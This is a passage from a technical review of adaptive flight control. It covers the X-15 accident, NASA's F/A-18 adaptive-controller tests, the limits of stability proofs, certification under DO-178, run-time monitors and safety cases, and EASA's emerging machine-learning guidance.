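| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The arcing motor drove a probe in a wingtip pod. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Thompson and Welsh found that the electrical noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains below their critical values and slowed their recovery. The MH-96's gain also determined when it switched on the small jets that steered the aircraft in thin air. Low gain may therefore explain why the jets worked only intermittently while the nose was drifting.

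The displays made the drift harder to recognise. Adams had switched the main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, but his later control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in normal mode. When the flight-data computer failed, he had no reliable backup at high altitude. Ground controllers had signs of a malfunction, yet kept telling him his heading was good. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if the controllers had aborted the mission.

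The original accident report speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the climb or the experiments, and emphasise his very high workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi similarly conclude in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) that the electrical, flight control and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions.

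The controller's role in the accident is clearest in the last 17 seconds. Adams had come out of a spin that began near Mach 5, and the aircraft was descending from 118,000 feet to about 65,000 feet, where the air is roughly twelve times as dense. The gain needed to fall quickly, but the MH-96 drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the resulting loads. They think Adams could probably have prevented this limit cycle by switching off the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he took direct control of the jets.

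The electrical fault therefore started the accident, and the controller then prevented the aircraft from completing its recovery. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### A simulated accident and a redesigned controller

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, began a spinning dive and entered a limit cycle, much as the real one had. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, and it never came out of the spin.

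This shows that such a loss could have caused a similar accident, but not that it caused the actual one. The later NASA reconstruction describes electrical noise, intermittent jets and misleading displays, but does not mention a tail surface reduced to a fifth of its normal effect. Dydek and colleagues also worked partly from radio transcripts because they believed no flight recordings were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published some in 1970.

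The redesigned controller that Dydek and colleagues present in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) combines scheduled gains with an adaptive law that allows for saturation. When a control surface reaches its limit, the law subtracts the resulting error and adapts only to the error that remains. In the simulation, the controller kept the aircraft under control after the failure that had caused the MH-96 to lose control. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with their controller, but one assumed failure is far too little evidence for that. They describe a limit on how far the surfaces could move, 30 degrees either way, but none on how fast, although the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in the real limit cycle. Their name for the design also refers only to saturation in magnitude.

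### Three simple controllers on the F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked industry and universities which adaptive control experiments it should fly. One recommendation was to test simple methods, which might be easier to verify. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe the result in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The team started with a conventional controller that used dynamic inversion, as the F-15's had, and added model reference adaptive control, which adjusts settings until the aircraft responds like a reference model.

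In roll, if pₘ is the model's roll rate and p the aircraft's, the tracking error is e = pₘ − p. The simplest law, with its constants combined into one learning rate Γ, is

dθ/dt = Γ·e·p

and the controller adds θ·p to the commanded roll acceleration. Suppose damage has reduced the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling, so that it rolls at 20 degrees per second when the model gives 16. Then e is −4. With an invented Γ of 0.005, θ changes by −0.4 per second. After half a second at those rates it is −0.2, and the controller is slowing the roll by 4 degrees per second squared.

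| Version | NASA's name | Adaptive parameters per axis | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | sMRAC | 1 | The basic law |
| Modified | onMRAC | 1 | Slower learning during fast motion, and a term to prevent overcorrection |
| Extended | onMRAC+ | 2 | A parameter σ that acts directly on the commanded acceleration |

The figures in the table are for pitch and roll, because yaw had no adaptation. Pitch had another parameter in every version, but the team tuned it to have almost no effect. They developed the modified version because, in the simulator, the simple version sometimes overcorrected until the control surfaces could not keep up and the aircraft became unstable.

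### Pilots' ratings

The pilots tested four simulated failures at 25,000 feet. As on the F-15, they rated quick moves and precise tracking separately, and ratings of 1 to 3 count as level one. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, report the last two failures in this table:

| Simulated failure | Quick moves with adaptation | Precise tracking with adaptation |
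|---|---|---|
| Pitch damping reduced by 80% | Better with all three versions | Little or no improvement |
| Roll damping reduced by 117%, so that it reinforced the roll | Better with all three | Back to level one with the extended version; mixed with the others |
| Sideways stick also commands pitch | The same or better | As good as undamaged with the extended version |
| Left stabilator frozen | No change in level | One pilot improved by a point with the simple version; the other saw no change |

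With no failure, the simple and modified versions kept level-one handling, but one pilot gave the extended version a rating of 5 for quick maneuvers. Its σ parameter oscillated during abrupt pitch commands and changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. The team had switched off σ's damping term in pitch to find out whether it was necessary, and simulations suggested that restoring it would help.

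Closer tracking of the reference model did not always mean better handling. After the loss of pitch damping, one pilot followed the model about as closely with the modified version as in the undamaged aircraft, but rated the handling 5 rather than 2. A certification requirement based only on tracking error would not have detected the worse handling.

### How a steady roll reversed the correction

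The modified version also caused a severe pilot-induced oscillation while the pilot was holding formation with the roll failure active. The wake from the lead aircraft's wingtip steadily pushed the F/A-18 into a roll, which gave the tracking error e a positive bias. At first θ had the right value to cancel the failure. Then the roll rate p became positive, which made e·p positive, and θ climbed to zero. About two seconds later, another positive roll rate pushed θ past zero to the opposite value, which doubled the effect of the failure.

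The rule that slowed learning during fast motion contributed to the problem because it let θ change quickly only when the roll rate was near zero. The team proposed filtering steady signals out of the inputs, which had already worked in pitch. X-15 engineers had added a similar filter to the MH-96's gain computer half a century earlier. In both aircraft, a signal unrelated to the quantity being corrected had changed the controller's settings.

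### NASA's case for simplicity

Hanson and colleagues assumed that "simpler is better", because simpler controllers should cost less to verify and be more acceptable to manufacturers and certifiers. They counted three sources of complexity: mathematical elements that need protection, such as integrators and divisions; constants that engineers have to tune; and the number of inputs and outputs. For each input, engineers have to examine the effects of noise, delay and failure.

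Schaefer and colleagues found that performance generally improved with complexity, though the modified version was slightly worse overall than the simple one. They estimated that adaptation improved average ratings for precise tracking by roughly 50 per cent. They also thought that the first adaptive parameter probably increased testing the most. Neither team measured the verification effort, and Hanson and colleagues declined to recommend a level of complexity. The flights therefore support the claim that a very small adaptive controller can be useful, but they don't show that one is easy enough to certify.

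### Why a proof of stability is not a margin

Designers of adaptive laws usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function. For the extended version's σ parameter, a simplified case shows what such a proof leaves out. Suppose an unknown constant disturbance d slows the roll. The tracking error then follows

de/dt = −ωe + d − σ

where ω is the speed of the reference model, and the learning rule is dσ/dt = Γe. Take

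V = e² + (σ − d)²/Γ

Differentiating gives dV/dt = −2ωe², because the other terms cancel. V never increases, so both errors stay bounded. This holds for any positive Γ, so it seems the designer can make learning as fast as they like.

But the calculation assumes that commands take effect immediately. With ω at 2 per second, the loop tolerates a delay in the adaptive command of 0.57 seconds when Γ = 4 but only 0.02 seconds when Γ = 100. The F-15's signal delay of about 0.05 seconds would have made the faster version unstable, yet the proof applies equally to both versions. Nguyen (2018) notes more generally, in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, that standard Lyapunov theory cannot predict how close a system is to instability. Gain and phase margins give certifiers that information for a fixed controller.

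A margin is even harder to calculate for the θ law, because it depends on how the pilot is flying. At a steady roll rate p, the law behaves as if the learning rate were Γp², so learning is 100 times as strong at 10 degrees per second as at 1. Like the redesigned F-15 networks, the modified version divides the learning rate by a term that grows with the input, in this case 1 + Np², where N is constant. This keeps the effective rate below Γ/N. An engineer could calculate a margin for that worst case, but the calculation would still treat p as constant.

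Disturbances can also make the parameters drift without limit while the aircraft's commands still look normal. Nguyen describes fixed bounds and damping terms as remedies that make tracking less accurate.

### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control is designed to separate the speed of learning from the tolerance to delay. Hovakimyan, who works on it at the University of Illinois, lists "separation between adaptation and robustness" among the method's topics. The controller estimates the disturbance very quickly but passes the estimate through a low-pass filter before using it, so fast changes in the estimate have little effect on the control surfaces.

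If the filter in the example above responds at a rate k of 5 per second, the tolerable delay approaches π/(2k), or about 0.31 seconds, as learning becomes faster, instead of shrinking towards zero. L1 theory also gives a condition for stability when the unknown error is in the roll damping. With the same numbers, this condition guarantees stability for errors up to about 4.6 per second. The actual limit for a constant error is 7 per second, so the guarantee is cautious. The designer also has to know in advance how large the error could be. These calculations are the basis for claims such as the "predictable robustness guarantees" promised in Mobility Engineering's *Flight Control System Virtually Eliminates Pilot Error*, a short promotional article with no technical detail.

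Critics reply that the guarantees come from the filter, and that very fast learning turns the controller into an ordinary fixed one. The example bears them out. If the estimate is almost perfect, the command becomes

u = k·e + kω∫e dt

which is a proportional-integral loop with gains k and kω. An engineer could build that loop directly, calculate its margins and submit it for certification with no adaptive software. Supporters can answer that L1 bounds also cover errors that change with time or with the aircraft's motion. That matters for a badly damaged aircraft, but the manufacturer would have to show that the adaptive version copes with damage that the fixed loop can't.

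### The civil certification record

After the F/A-18 flights, Schaefer and colleagues wrote that the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. Nguyen, who led NASA's research group on advanced control, said in January 2018 that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. Nguyen gives the Boeing 787's gust-smoothing system as an example of advanced flight control, so a controller in airline service can be advanced without being adaptive.

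Nguyen's statement is good evidence that half a century of flight tests had not produced a certified adaptive controller by 2018, but it is almost nine years old and can't show whether that is still true in late 2026. Since its F/A-18 flights, NASA has adopted an adaptive gain in the autopilot design for its Space Launch System rocket. That gain responds to errors in the rocket's motion and to unwanted oscillations, much as the MH-96's did, but the rocket is not a civil aircraft.

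## What happens when software certification rules are applied to adaptive systems

Between 2008 and 2016, researchers at NASA and its contractors published three studies of how adaptive software would fare under civil certification rules, mainly DO-178. The standard calls for engineers to specify and verify correct behaviour before flight, but an adaptive controller determines some of its behaviour in flight. The studies are research, not regulatory rulings. The FAA sponsored the 2016 study, which carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy.

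### The items that become harder

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, summarised DO-178B as 25 items and marked six as harder for a controller that learns. Four concern the controller directly: its performance requirements, its software requirements (including those derived from the design), the verification plan and the test cases. The other two are the certification plan and the life cycle data (the records of development). These two are harder partly because of the first four and partly because nobody has settled how to design and test such systems. Engineers also tend to adjust a controller in simulation until it works, without recording the failed attempts, whereas DO-178B expects them to define the tests before they write any code. Jacklin thought the crux of a certification plan would be verifying that the controller learns the correct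 values, stably and fast enough.

Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin conceded that a manufacturer could write all the documents, but pointed out that DO-178B gives no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineers it authorises to review designs must judge that, and in 2008 they had no precedent because the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller. This reasoning is partly circular, since the first successful application would supply the precedent.

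Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, went into more detail. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the technology, and then Honeywell worked through the objectives of DO-178C for an example flight controller. The controller learns new settings by comparing the aircraft's response with a model, but uses them only when a pilot's command, a health-monitoring system or a failure triggers the change. The team left out gain-scheduled controllers because standard methods already cover them, and also networks that stay fixed after training. They ran short of resources and could not decide whether some objectives posed special difficulties. Their results differ from Jacklin's in several places:

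| Item | Jacklin | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Test cases | Harder | Harder |
| Tracing requirements to code | No harder | Harder |
| Qualifying software tools | No harder | Harder |
| Following coding standards | No harder | Possibly no harder |
| Measuring test coverage of the code | Not listed separately | Existing measures insufficient |

The disagreement about tracing is mostly over what counts as success. An engineer can link requirements to code for any program. Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether those links could show that the code contains all the intended behaviour and nothing else. This is much harder to show if the behaviour keeps changing.

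The third study, by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), covered a wider range of software. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) sorted adaptive and artificial intelligence algorithms into categories and identified the certification problems of each. They traced these problems to the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's behaviour before it operates. In a conference paper with the same title, they also proposed ways to reduce the problems on unmanned aircraft.

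Military customers, who can accept more risk than a civil regulator, had already adopted some adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing was using it in production versions of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb, while no commercial aircraft had a comparable controller.

### Writing a requirement for a controller that learns

A requirement for a gain-scheduled controller might read: "At Mach 0.6 and 20,000 feet, a pitch-rate error of 2 degrees per second shall produce an elevator command of 3.6 degrees, to within 0.1 degrees." (The numbers are invented.) The controller multiplies the error by the gain stored for that flight condition, here 1.8, to get the command. A tester enters the three inputs, reads the output and records a pass or a failure. Because the stored gain doesn't change, the same test will give the same result next year.

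If the controller learns its gain, the gain may still be 1.8 after an uneventful flight but rise to 2.4 after a control surface loses some of its effect. The same inputs then produce a command of 4.8 degrees. The damaged aircraft may need that command, so the tester cannot call it wrong, and the original requirement no longer describes correct behaviour.

A requirement can instead specify the learning formula, for example that the gain shall change at a given rate for a given error. A tester can check this easily, and it is probably the strongest argument for the developers who thought DO-178B was sufficient. But the test only shows that the program follows the formula, not that the formula keeps the aircraft controllable.

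Another way to write the requirement is to specify the outcome, such as "After a control surface fails, the aircraft shall follow the pilot's commands again within five seconds." This is what the airline wants, but the tester needs to know which surface failed, how it failed and what the pilot was doing. Jacklin observes that engineers often know the requirements for adaptive controllers only "notionally". The standard Lyapunov proof can't establish the five-second limit, because it shows that errors stay bounded or eventually shrink, but not how quickly.

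A third version limits the gain: "The gain shall stay between 1.2 and 2.4, and the aircraft shall be stable throughout that range." This is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. A simple limiter can keep the gain within the range, but showing stability requires analysis because the range contains infinitely many values. The analysis also has to account for changes in the gain, since a system can be stable at every fixed setting and unstable while the setting changes, as with the two controllers blended or switched in the fuzzy example.

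The airworthiness rules themselves are less of an obstacle than one might expect. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the American rules for airliners do not mention gain or phase margins. The rules require, for instance, that short-period oscillations be heavily damped, which engineers can demonstrate in flight. A learning controller could pass that test, but the flight would show damping only for the settings the controller had learned by then.

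### Why full code coverage says little

In a conventional controller, different behaviour often comes from different branches of the code, so engineers can use code coverage to find much of what the tests have missed. Coverage is less informative for a learning controller, because the same few lines can produce very different behaviour as the controller's parameters change.

A common learning step is

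w_new = w + G·x·(d − w·x)

where w is a weight, x its input, d the desired output and G the speed of learning. If a correct weight exists, each step multiplies the remaining error in w by 1 − G·x². Take G = 0.1. With an input of 2, the factor is 0.6 and the error quickly disappears. With an input of 5, the factor is −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half at each step. An initial error of 0.1 becomes about 0.76 in size after five steps.

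This step contains no decisions, so a single test with an input of 2 runs all of it and gives full coverage even at Level A. The test would not reveal that larger inputs make the weight diverge. A second test with an input of 5 might reveal it, but full coverage doesn't require one.

Engineers usually keep testing manageable by dividing inputs into equivalence classes, ranges where they expect the software to behave the same way, and testing a few values from each. The F-15 networks that learned in flight had 23 weights, so even ten ranges per weight would give 10²³ combinations, before counting speed, altitude or the pilot's inputs.

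Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that certifiers need a measure of how much of the learned range the engineers have verified and a way to divide that range into a small number of classes, neither of which existed when they wrote. Formal methods can prove facts about every path through a program, but those proofs do not measure coverage of the learned values.

Their further argument, that a tester cannot predict the correct output because the learned state is unobservable and therefore unknown, is too strong. They acknowledge elsewhere that their example controller is deterministic once the engineer specifies all the starting conditions, including the learned values. A laboratory tester can load a set of weights and calculate the expected output, and the F-15 team recorded its weights in flight. The harder problem is knowing which of the enormous number of possible sets of weights to load.

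Learning also complicates timing checks and redundancy. DO-178 requires engineers to check that a program always finishes its calculations in time, which is difficult if a network adds units as it learns, as the one in the first F-15 experiment did. A cap on the number of units would solve this but would limit learning somewhat. The problem with redundancy is harder to fix. Jacklin notes that two dissimilar programs usually protect against design errors by calculating the same answer in different ways. Two learning controllers may reach the same final state in different ways, so comparing them before they reach it could indicate a fault when both are working properly.

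### Requirements for the whole system

Wilkinson and colleagues considered the problem mainly one of writing correct and complete requirements, so they proposed starting with the aircraft system and not with its software. Engineers would first decide what must hold whatever the controller learns, then pass those properties down to DO-178C as ordinary requirements. They set five objectives for their example controller:

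| System objective | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Learning is stable and converges by design | Mathematical models and proofs |
| Learning stays stable and converges in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors with a recovery action |
| The adaptive part acts only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
| Switching causes no dangerous jolt | A gradual transition; learning before the switch |
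| The controller does not learn from noise | A dead zone that blocks learning from very small signals |

Limiters and switches make an adaptive system easier to certify because a verifier can test them in the usual way. But the NF-15B had learning limits, monitors and dead zones, and its networks still produced oscillations, during which a dead zone blocked a useful correction. A manufacturer could therefore verify that a dead zone worked as specified and still have specified the wrong size.

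The team thought their approach would fit within the existing regulations without major change. They warned that some necessary analysis tools did not exist and recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system. The earlier *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013) had presented the work as preliminary research. Nguyen was still raising "certification gaps" in 2018, a decade after Jacklin used the phrase in a title.

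Jacklin saw two ways to close the reliability gap. The manufacturer could give the adaptive controller a smaller task, which would make its requirements and tests more specific, or add tools that check the controller's condition in flight. NASA had tried one such tool for the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. The tool added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the stability margins from the response.

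Jacklin gives a Cirrus autopilot as an example of a narrower task. Its wings-level button could recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The button was certified as part of the autopilot, which the pilot chooses to use, and not as an automatic adaptive controller. Jacklin thought an adaptive function might also qualify at a lower safety category if the pilot had to activate it. That would help only if the pilot could fly safely without the function, which is doubtful for one meant to save a badly damaged aircraft.

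### Safety cases

Certification normally examines software in its final form. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, pointed out in *Runtime Certification?* (2008) that adaptive systems modify or create functions while they run, so their final form does not exist at the time of certification. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, he proposed doing some of the verification while the system operates.

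His alternative to a fixed list of evidence is a safety case, which sets out claims about safety, the evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. British regulators already used safety cases for air traffic management and defence. Under DO-178 the manufacturer produces the evidence the standard specifies, but the argument that this evidence shows the aircraft is safe remains implicit.

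In the lecture *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby associates Level B of DO-178B, which has 65 objectives, with one failure in 10 million hours, and Level A, which has 66, with one in a billion hours. Demonstrating the Level A rate by testing alone would take about 114,000 years. Level A also requires more independent checking, but the standard contains no calculation showing that the extra work makes failures a hundred times less likely.

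For the learned gain in the earlier example, a safety case might claim that learning cannot make the aircraft unstable in pitch. The evidence would be a stability proof for gains that vary between 1.2 and 2.4, together with tests of the limiter. The argument would also state its assumptions, for instance that the tail keeps at least 70 per cent of its normal effect and that signals arrive within 0.05 seconds. In the notation of Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*,

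A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that the claim C follows from the system's design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. The learning can then affect how well the aircraft flies but not whether it is stable, as long as the assumptions hold.

Rushby recommended that run-time monitors check these assumptions instead of the software's requirements. A program developed under DO-178B seldom violates its requirements, even when the system around it is malfunctioning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out, and the crew found some of its fuel tanks critically low. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier controlled the data bus that carried their output. That computer could not use the bus, but further backups did not take over because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. A monitor that checked whether the selected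 computer could transmit might have caught the problem.

A monitor can be simple enough for engineers to prove its program correct. Rushby calls such a monitor "possibly perfect", meaning that an assessor assigns a probability to its having any flaw at all. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is flawed, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 10 million. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the two probabilities can be multiplied in this way, but assessors still need other evidence to establish each one.

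The weak point is the safety argument, because a large safety case can look convincing and still contain a mistake. Rushby cites several published safety cases in which John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws. If the argument omits an assumption, even a perfect monitor will check the wrong things. Rushby concedes that DO-178B at least sets a minimum standard. He wanted automated solvers to check safety arguments for missing assumptions, but a solver can only check the model the engineer gives it.

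### A simple controller in reserve

With the Simplex architecture, which Rushby credits to Lui Sha, engineers don't have to prove that the learning controller is safe. The learning controller, which is uncertified, flies the aircraft inside a boundary, and a simple certified controller takes over if the aircraft gets too close to it. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby compares the boundary to a guardrail. Engineers can define the boundary with a Lyapunov function V for the simple controller. If that controller always makes V fall whenever V is below some value c, it can recover the aircraft from anywhere V < c.

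The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose the bank angle φ must not exceed 60 degrees and the simple controller can slow a roll by a = 20 degrees per second squared. If the aircraft is rolling at p = 40 degrees per second, it needs

p²/2a = 1,600/40 = 40 degrees

to stop. A delay of T = 0.1 seconds adds another 4 degrees. The simple controller therefore has to take over when

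φ + pT + p²/2a = 60

which is at a bank angle of 16 degrees. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the roll rate doesn't rise during the delay.) A monitor that waited for 60 degrees would be far too late, as the F-15 team's first monitor was in simulation.

Certification then depends on the boundary, the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, all of which can stay fixed. The learning software must still not interfere with them, for example by using up the computer's time, but engineers no longer have to show that every weight it might learn is safe.

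Rushby found this arrangement attractive because it could improve an undamaged aircraft's trim and reduce the work of gain scheduling. An aircraft may have as many as 30 gain schedules, and engineers have to certify each one and the transitions between them. The reserve controllers would only need to be safe, not pleasant to fly, so there could be fewer of them. The saving is plausible, but Rushby gives no cost comparison, and the manufacturer would also have to pay for the monitor and the adaptive controller.

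*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces a related approach called safety filtering, in which the monitor changes an unsafe command instead of replacing the whole controller. One version uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter alters the command just enough to maintain

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

If h is height above a minimum altitude and k is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. The filter must still account for what the aircraft can do, because a command to stop descending is useless if the aircraft cannot carry it out.

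This technology has been tested in flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet, and cites ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a flight demonstration with monitors around a neural network for collision avoidance. These were research flights, not certifications. A monitor alone also cannot provide all the assurance needed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that run-time monitoring, formal verification and architectural restrictions each satisfied only some of the objectives.

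### When damage moves the boundary

The guardrail is least useful when the aircraft is damaged, which is the situation adaptive flight control was largely meant for. In the example above, suppose damage halves the simple controller's ability to stop a roll, from 20 to 10 degrees per second squared. At 40 degrees per second, the aircraft now needs 80 degrees to stop instead of 40. If the monitor still hands over at 16 degrees of bank, the aircraft will roll to 100 degrees, far beyond the limit of 60. The monitor and switch will have worked as certified, but the handover boundary was set for the undamaged aircraft.

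Engineers could calculate a new boundary if they knew the damage, but Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about the damage in advance. For example, "part of one flight surface is missing" doesn't specify which part, or whether it came off cleanly or is still flapping. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a controller that reconfigures itself after damage may have no calculable limits and no backup to return to, so its approval may depend entirely on analysis done before it enters service. That analysis also relies on assumptions about the damage, because a Lyapunov proof uses a model of the aircraft that the damage may invalidate.

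One could remove the guardrail after severe damage and let the adaptive controller do whatever it can. But something has to decide when to remove it. A simplified version of Rushby's formula for the risk per flight is

risk = f·c₁·m + (1 − f)·c₂·t

Here f is the proportion of flights that need the adaptive mode, m is the chance that the system fails to enter the mode when needed, and t is the chance that it enters the mode wrongly. The losses from those two mistakes are c₁ and c₂.

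Suppose, using invented probabilities, that one flight in 10 million needs the adaptive mode and would be lost without it, and that one wrong switch in ten destroys a healthy aircraft. Even if the system always detects real damage and prevents the loss, it destroys more aircraft than it saves if it switches wrongly more than once in a million flights. Nearly all flights are made by healthy aircraft, so there are far more opportunities for a wrong switch than for a rescue.

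Extreme but real measurements can also look like faults. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a major upset when their flight displays reset. The monitoring logic had treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. Rushby concluded that an automatic switch to a damage mode would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual switch.

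Rushby also questioned whether rare accidents justify adaptive control. Its supporters often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and reached Sioux City on engine thrust, and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved to its limit. In both cases, Rushby would prefer to improve the aeroplane itself. More fault-tolerant hydraulics and rudders are easier to specify and test than a controller for unknown damage, but they don't help aircraft already in service or address failures that designers did not foresee.

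## EASA's guidance for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and engines for the EU, is first writing rules for models that engineers train on data and freeze before delivery. These are an easier case than a controller that learns in flight. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that a trained model is fit for its intended use. By late 2026 EASA had published detailed guidance and a proposed rule text, but it was still working on the rules that would apply them to engines and aircraft.

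### From a joint study to a proposed rule

Learning assurance began with a 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up working on a system that guides landings from camera images. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the study produced the first proposed safety guidelines for such systems. EASA then developed the idea in a series of non-binding concept papers that describe what it is likely to expect of manufacturers.

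| Date | Document | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Study with Daedalean | Learning assurance for neural networks |
| December 2021 | First concept paper | Level 1: AI assists a person, who makes every decision |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Adds Level 2: AI can act, but a person oversees it and can override it |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Proposed specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
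| June 2026 | Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3: AI has full authority, with remote supervision or none |

EASA became less ambitious about what it could demand. In an early draft quoted by Aviation Today (2021), it described the main challenge as providing "guarantees" that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data. In Concept Paper Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA changed this to "an adequate level of confidence". The mathematics of generalisation, described below, explains why a guarantee was not achievable.

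### The AI Act and the state of the rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many industries. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the aviation law on which EASA's rules are based, so that those rules take the requirements into account. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, divides the work into stages. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out a general framework. Later stages will adapt the rules for each field, including Regulation 748/2012, under which EASA certifies engines and aircraft. An engine maker therefore can't rely on NPA 2025-07 alone to learn how to certify a neural network in a FADEC.

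AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The comment period for the first closed in March. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. The underlying law may also change. Nine days after EASA published the NPA, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out amendments to the AI Act and the Basic Regulation meant to simplify the new AI rules.

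In the meantime, EASA can apply Issue 02 to a single project through a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will handle a question the existing rules do not cover.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to cover the aspects of machine learning that DO-178 and related standards do not. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents as due in mid-2027.

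### An example network and its operating limits

In conventional development, engineers work down from aircraft requirements to code and then back up through tests, which gives the process a V shape. EASA extends the V to a W. After setting the requirements, engineers prepare data, train a model and verify it. They then convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify that too.

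To illustrate the steps, suppose that a fixed network estimates turbine temperature from fuel flow, core speed, altitude and inlet air temperature. If the estimate disagrees with the temperature sensor, the system warns the crew that the sensor may be drifting. The engine controller continues to use the sensor and never acts on the estimate. The safety assessment puts the network at assurance level C, and its error must not exceed 15 °C.

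The applicant first describes the conditions in which the whole system must work, which EASA calls the operational domain. The operational design domain is a version of this for the part that contains the network, with added details such as sensor accuracy. Its ranges can depend on one another. For example, air at 30 °C is ordinary at sea level but not at 35,000 feet. The design domain may be narrower than the operational domain, but the system must then work without the network in the remaining conditions. In exceptional cases it may be wider, because training slightly beyond a limit can improve the network's accuracy near it.

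EASA also asks for requirements on monitoring these limits in operation, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data. Because the domain determines which data the engineers collect, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats it as a key part of the developer's argument. Experts in the system and in machine learning have to review the domain's limits, since a parameter missing at this stage will probably be missing from the data and the tests too.

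### Requirements for the data

Engineers then write requirements for the data. EASA wants the requirements to cover accuracy, resolution, protection from corruption, relevance to the intended use, and origin. The applicant must be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every operation on it, such as removing an outlier or filling in a missing value.

Such requirements might have kept the F-15 team from training its first network on data for the wrong engine nozzles. Under Issue 02, the team would have had to record where the data came from and show that they were relevant to the aircraft. EASA also prefers test data from real operation, which could have exposed the error. But a reviewer would still have had to realise that nozzle shape mattered.

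The applicant divides the data into three sets. Engineers train the network on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and keep the test set for checking the finished network. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

That condition is weaker than it sounds. If the estimator's data contain one reading per second, engineers could put the odd-numbered seconds in the training set and the even-numbered ones in the test set. The sets would share no data point, but each test reading would be almost identical to the training readings just before and after it. Keeping whole flights separate would be a better test, and keeping whole engines separate would be better still, because the estimator has to work on engines that were not in its training data.

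### The 800 empty cells

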